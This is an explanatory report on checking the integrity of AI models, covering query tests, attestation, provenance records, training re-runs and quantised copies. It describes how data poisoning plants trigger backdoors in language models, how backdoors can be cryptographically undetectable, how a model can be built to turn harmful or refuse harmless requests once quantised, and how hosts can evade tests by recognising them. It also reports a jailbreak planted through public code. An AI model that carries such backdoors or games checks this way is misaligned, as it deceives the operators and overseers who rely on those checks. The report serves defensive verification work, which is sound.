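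Zhu and colleagues then tested commercial hosts. Their rank test reported a difference in 96.2% of trials for Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius and in 98.8% at Novita. This doesn't establish that either company had substituted a model, because different serving software or settings might have the same effect. For Mistral-7B at Hugging Face, MMD reported a difference in every trial, while the rank test did so in 18.8%. A missing space at the start of each answer caused MMD's high rate, which fell to 21.1% once the researchers restored the space.

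Harmless differences in hardware can also cause false alarms. When the researchers moved Llama from one type of NVIDIA card to another, the rank test raised an alarm in 9.4% of trials and MMD in 14.2%, instead of the intended 5%. The hospital should therefore repeat a failed test with new prompts and ask the host about its settings before making any accusation.

### Hosts that recognise a test

A host that knows which requests are tests can answer them with the original model and everything else with the substitute. Public benchmarks are the easiest to recognise, because the host can keep a list of their questions. Repeated prompts are also suspicious. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the MMD test used ten prompts, each sent ten times.

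VerIDeep and TamperNN's boundary method use pictures close to real ones so that the host won't recognise the check. This helps the first time, but the owner may send the same few pictures at every check, and a host can easily notice repeated files. TamperNN's random black-and-white pictures look nothing like a customer's normal requests.

The rank test is harder to spot because it uses each prompt once and the prompts can be ordinary. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. A host could add those prompts to its list, so the hospital would do better to use questions it has never published. The researchers haven't tested their method against a host that knows how it works, and they suggest that such a host might send the original model only the prompts likely to produce a revealing score.

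Another approach checks real answers, so the host has no test queries to recognise. *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) does this for image classifiers. Before handing over the model, the owner retrains its last layer to give, say, 100 outputs for a ten-class task. Secret groups of these outputs each encode the same answer, so a host that changes the answer without knowing the groups will probably make them inconsistent. The owner also trains a small network to predict a 64-bit code for the output directly from the picture. If the host returns a valid answer to a different picture, the output's code probably won't match the prediction.

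Comiter and colleagues scored CheckNet's detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest and dishonest results. It scored 0.98 to 0.99 for random answers and 0.95 to 0.97 for altered ones, but only 0.87 to 0.88 for old answers the host resent. The experiments did not test changes to the weights. A host running a model with a well-made backdoor would return consistent outputs for most pictures, so CheckNet would have little to detect.

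### Measuring the power use of small devices

The owner of a device in the field may have physical access to it even if the model's files are locked. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) used this access to check models on a small microcontroller, the kind of chip found in sensors and wearables, by measuring the current it drew. A processor's power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles, so altered weights change that current.

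Researchers put a small resistor in the device's power supply and measured the voltage across it 96 million times a second. While the device was in a known good state, they ran the same input 500 times. They filtered each recording to keep only frequencies near 225 kilohertz, where this device's calculations showed up most clearly. They used one recording as the template and calculated how closely each of the other 499 matched it. To check the device later, the owner runs the same input a few more times and tests statistically whether the new recordings match the template less closely than the original 499 did.

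Paul and Zuzak tried this on four small models with three kinds of alteration: backdoors, poisoned training and flipped bits. With five recordings per check, they detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of unaltered ones. In a separate experiment on a model that recognises handwritten digits, they detected all 100 single-bit changes.

The results were far worse with three recordings. For a model that recognises spoken words, the method detected 16 of 100 bit-flip attacks and wrongly flagged 77 of 100 unaltered models. Less data would be expected to cause missed attacks, but not false alarms. Paul and Zuzak set the test to raise an alarm only when chance was an extremely unlikely explanation, which should keep false alarms rare however few recordings there are. The high number of false alarms suggests that conditions varied between recordings in a way the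 test doesn't allow for. The perfect results with five recordings need confirmation on other devices.

The template is specific to one device, and the owner has to make a new one after every model update. A failing component or a change in temperature can also trigger an alarm. Cloud customers can't use the method because they can't attach anything to the host's power supply.

### Choosing a check

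The last column of the table is about a host, or an attacker on a device, that recognises test inputs and runs the original model on them.

| Method | Access the verifier needs | What the verifier relies on | Smallest change in the tests | Answering tests with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A signed measurement and published digests | The chip maker, and everyone who can open the machine | Any bit of a measured file, by design | Doesn't work if requests are encrypted for the measured program |
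| VerIDeep | The original model, and labels from the host | Repeatable answers | 1% of a small model's weights, detected over 95% of the time | Defeats the check |
| TamperNN | Labels, and for some methods the original model | Repeatable answers | Missed a change that cost 0.02% accuracy | Defeats the check |
| Rank test | The original model and 100 answers | Matching settings and software | 4-bit copies, some of the time | Defeats the check, but ordinary prompts are hard to recognise |
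| CheckNet | Control of the model's last layer | Secret groups of outputs | Changed answers; weights not tested | Doesn't apply, because every answer is checked |
| Michscan | A resistor in the device's power supply | A device that was sound at the start | One bit | Could work if the device has room for both models |

A hospital that rents a model should make attestation a condition of the contract, because no query test comes close to detecting a single changed weight in a large language model. The contract should also require requests to be encrypted so that only the attested program can decrypt them. Otherwise, the host can attest one machine and process the requests on another.

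The rank test doesn't depend on the processor's key, so it could reveal a crude substitution even if the attestation was forged. It is also quick enough to run every month. The trusted copy generates 10,000 answers of up to 30 tokens each, or at most 300,000 tokens. At the 943 tokens per second that Cai and colleagues measured for a protected 8-billion-weight model, 300,000 tokens take a little over five minutes on one card, which the hospital could rent from a different company.

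## Alteration before the reference copy was made, and in converted copies

The main objection to integrity checks is that they can show that a file has not changed since the laboratory recorded its digest, but not that the file was sound at that point. This matters because backdoors are not hard to plant during training, and tests do not reliably find them afterwards.

### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

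Data poisoning, which Banerjee and Aarne rank as the main threat to integrity, needs no access to the laboratory's systems. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which would be hard to insert unnoticed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and repeated each combination three times. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen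 tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

To measure the effect, they gave each model 300 new prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. A set of 100 documents was not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

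The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results make poisoning look much more practical, but they don't show a complete attack on a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model was small by current standards. The experiments didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

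Banerjee and Aarne describe one case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly put text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the restrictions of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim deserves some caution.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A laboratory that tests a finished model for backdoors before signing it may miss them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no such test can work in any reasonable time. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

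Their first construction works with any classifier. The company adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the component gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise the original model answers. The bank can't forge a signature, so it can't find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on them too. But the backdoor is undetectable only to someone who just queries the model, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the extra component from a bank that reads the weights.

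The second construction fools even a bank that inspects all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. One example is a small network that computes

h(x) = sign(Σ w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub>·x + b<sub>i</sub>)))

The training program draws g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> at random, keeps them fixed and learns only the weights w<sub>i</sub>. The dishonest company instead chooses a secret key k and draws each g<sub>i</sub> so that g<sub>i</sub>·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), this reverses the sign of every term and therefore of the answer.

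The bank could tell these numbers from truly random ones only by solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard for any practical computer, and base new encryption methods on them. But anyone who sees an input before and after the company alters it can subtract one from the other to get the secret, k.

This proof does not cover large language models, whose training repeatedly adjusts the initial random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. Their summary claim that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" is broader than their theorems, but nobody can promise a general test that finds every backdoor.

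An outsider who can only poison the data has less power than the dishonest company. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach a model a secret trigger rule through labelled examples alone. If a model can learn the rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with the same number can repeat the training and learn it too, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded when the rule was easy and failed when it was hard.

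The result is of limited use to the hospital because applying it requires a collection of inputs containing the trigger, which the hospital is unlikely to have before an attack. Kaneko also covers only how to work out the trigger rule, not how to detect that a model has a backdoor.

### Extending the record back to training

If tests can't establish that a model is sound, the laboratory can start its records before the reference copy is made, with a provenance attestation (a signed record of how it made the model). An operator can then check the reference copy's history as well as its digest.

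Software makers already grade such records with Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that Google published in 2021 and later gave to OpenSSF. The first three columns of the table follow SLSA's *Build* track, and the last column applies that track's levels to training.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection | For a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No record |
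| 1 | A record of how the maker built the package | Against mistakes | The laboratory lists its data, code and settings |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Against tampering after the build | The training service writes and signs the list |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Against tampering during the build | The engineer who starts the run can't falsify the record |

SLSA 1.2, the current version, also has a separate track for source code. This would be relevant to an attack like the one on Amazon Q, in which the build service worked correctly but built malicious code.

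Higher levels are difficult to reach for training. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains why, based on Google's experience. Training runs are long and need special hardware, which makes them hard to isolate. Engineers can load new data or code into a run that has already started. Datasets also change as people clean, copy and extend them, often without a new version number.

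Google was considering several ways to collect the record. The libraries that read data and save checkpoints can log each use, but files that a program reads some other way won't be logged. The storage system's own logs cover every file, but matching their entries to particular datasets and models is hard. The best option is an isolated environment that allows only the inputs on a declared list, but every team has to work inside it.

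The laboratory also has to decide how much detail to record. A dataset's name takes one line but doesn't identify its exact contents. A digest for every document takes much more space, but if someone later discovers 250 poisoned documents, investigators can look up which models were trained on them. Even this record can't show that the data were clean, because a Level 3 attestation for a model trained on poisoned text would still be accurate.

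The record also has to be tied to the right files. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that claims about training data and security scans are rarely cryptographically linked to the model they describe. They propose a gate that checks the attestations before a model can enter a training or production system. At the hospital, the gate could reject any model whose attestation doesn't contain the digest of the files on disk.

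### Re-running part of the training

An attestation still requires an outsider to trust the laboratory. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed a way for an outsider to check the attestation.

During training, the laboratory saves checkpoints at intervals. It then builds a hash tree, like the ones that protect disk blocks, from the following information:

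- the network's design and the training method
- the digests of the training data
- the weights at each checkpoint, and the number of training steps taken to reach it
- which data the laboratory used between each checkpoint and the next
- anything else needed to resume, such as the state of the random number generator

The laboratory signs the root hash. Later, the verifier randomly picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, and the laboratory hands over the weights and data only for those intervals. The verifier confirms that they belong to the signed tree, repeats the training from one checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The laboratory must not know in advance which intervals will be picked, or it could cheat on the others.

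Suppose training has N intervals, the laboratory falsified one, and the verifier checks v of them. The chance of missing the false one is

(N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × … × (N − v)/(N − v + 1) = (N − v)/N

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The chance of catching it is therefore v/N. If the laboratory falsified a intervals, the chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − a/N)<sup>v</sup>. The table gives the exact chances of catching at least one when N is 2,500.

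| False intervals | 50 checked | 250 checked | 1,250 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 41% | 97% |
| 100 | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Checking 50 intervals takes only 2% of the original computation and works well against widespread cheating. It is weak against a single false interval, and Berghoff points out that one interval can hide a lot. The laboratory could claim an ordinary number of steps for it while training for much longer on poisoned data. The verifier could favour intervals in which the weights changed more than usual, but a careful attacker could falsify neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change out.

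Storing 2,500 checkpoints of a 14-gigabyte model also takes 35 terabytes, not counting the extra data that most training programs need to resume.

Even a complete re-run doesn't show that the data were clean. If the 250 poisoned documents are in the declared dataset, repeating the training reproduces the backdoor and the check passes. The check also passes with the tampered random numbers in the bank example if the record lists the initial weights and the verifier starts from them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the randomness, or that several parties generate it together. A random seed chosen by the verifier before training, and used with a standard public generator, would work.

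### When the same training gives different weights

Berghoff assumes that repeating a training step always gives the same weights. On graphics processors it often doesn't, because of the same rounding differences that make identical language models give different answers. These differences feed into every later step, so an honest laboratory's checkpoint can fail a comparison of digests.

The laboratory can reduce the problem by fixing the order of calculations and having the verifier use the same type of card and the same software. This tends to slow training and is hard to do when a run is spread over thousands of cards. Starting each re-run from a saved checkpoint also helps, because the differences can grow only until the next checkpoint.

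Otherwise the verifier has to accept weights that are close but not identical, so an attacker can make small changes within the tolerance. Suppose a neuron multiplies 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1, by its weights and adds up the results, and the verifier lets each weight differ by up to 0.001. Random errors of 0.001 mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.064. An attacker who changes every weight by 0.001 in the same direction can shift it by 4.096, 64 times as much. With a tolerance, the chance of detection is at most v/N, because even a re-run of the false interval may not reveal the change.

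### Between the end of training and publication

The record of training ends at the last checkpoint, but the laboratory may spend weeks testing and packaging the model before publication, which gives an insider time to alter it. Signing the model at the last checkpoint and again at publication, as CoSAI advises, helps only if someone compares the two sets of digests.

Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the trainer, the identity that starts the training job, from the publisher, which uploads the result. If the training job automatically signs its output and the publishing system rejects anything without that signature, an insider who controls only the upload or the storage can't substitute another model. Google's signing software can also sign every checkpoint. This protects an interrupted run, which an intruder could otherwise make resume from an altered checkpoint. In 2024 the option was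 off by default because signing very large checkpoints can delay training.

The two digests may also differ because staff split the weights into shards, changed the number format or quantised them before publication. The comparison then fails even though nobody has done anything wrong, unless the laboratory has recorded each of these steps.

### Why converted copies need their own signatures

Many operators run only a smaller or specialised version of a model, which they often download from someone other than the original laboratory. The laboratory's signature on its own files doesn't cover such a version, so CoSAI advises whoever makes it to sign it.

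| Conversion | What it does to the weights | Whether others can repeat it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Rounds them to fewer bits | Usually, with the same tool and settings |
| Merging | Combines several models, or adds an adapter to its base model | Usually, because the arithmetic is simple |
| Fine-tuning | Trains them further on new data | Often not, for the reasons above |

Some quantisation tools use sample texts to decide how to round, and anyone repeating the conversion needs the same texts. Conversion still takes far less computation than training, so the hospital can download the signed original, verify it, quantise it and record a digest of the result instead of trusting a stranger's converted copy.

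### Models that turn harmful when quantised

Doing its own conversion protects the hospital from a dishonest converter, but not from a dishonest maker, who can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantisation.

The trick relies on rounding. Suppose a model gives a safety warning when ten weights add up to more than 3.2. Each weight is 0.34, so the total is 3.4 and the model gives the warning. A quantisation tool that rounds to the nearest tenth turns each weight into 0.3, so the total falls to 3.0 and the model no longer gives the warning.

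In 2024 Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed how to hide harmful behaviour in a language model so that it appears only after the model is quantised. The attacker first fine-tunes a model to misbehave, quantises it, and works out the range of values for each weight that would round to the same quantised number. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well again while keeping every weight within its range. The published model passes its tests, but anyone who quantises it with the expected method gets exactly the harmful version.

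Their examples included models that wrote insecure code, refused harmless requests or inserted chosen content into answers. In 2025 the group extended the attack to the more complicated quantisation methods used with GGUF files. The share of insecure code differed by as much as 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantised versions of a model.

Digests don't help here because the original has a valid signature, the conversion is honest, and repeating it gives the same bytes. The attacker must be the maker, or someone who altered the model before the maker signed it. They must also guess which quantisation method people will use, which is easy because a few methods are very common. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising could break the attack, but an attacker who expects this might adapt. Operators should still test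 the version they will run, since a good score for the original is little evidence of how a quantised copy will behave.

### What a record of conversion should contain

CoSAI's general form for a provenance claim also suits conversions. To be useful to the hospital, the signed record would need to contain:

- the root digest of each input model, and the identity that signed it
- the digests of any adapters, fine-tuning data or sample texts
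- the conversion tool's name, version and digest
- every setting, such as the number of bits, the layers left unquantised, the proportions of a merge and any random seed
- the hardware and library versions, if they affect the result
- the root digest of the output
- the results of tests on the output, and the digest of the test set
- the identity of the person or system that ran the conversion

The hospital starts with the record for its own copy and checks that the output digest matches the files on disk. It then looks up the input digest in the previous record and continues back to the laboratory's release, checking at each stage that it trusts the signer. If a conversion takes little computing to repeat, the hospital can repeat it and compare the digests. If someone later finds a backdoor in the original, the same records show which converted copies came from it. Those copies need testing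 too, because conversion may not have removed the backdoor.

Many models will have a gap in this chain. If a converter signs a copy without recording the input, that copy could have come from any model. The hospital then has only the converter's word for what the copy is, even if the original laboratory signed its own files carefully.
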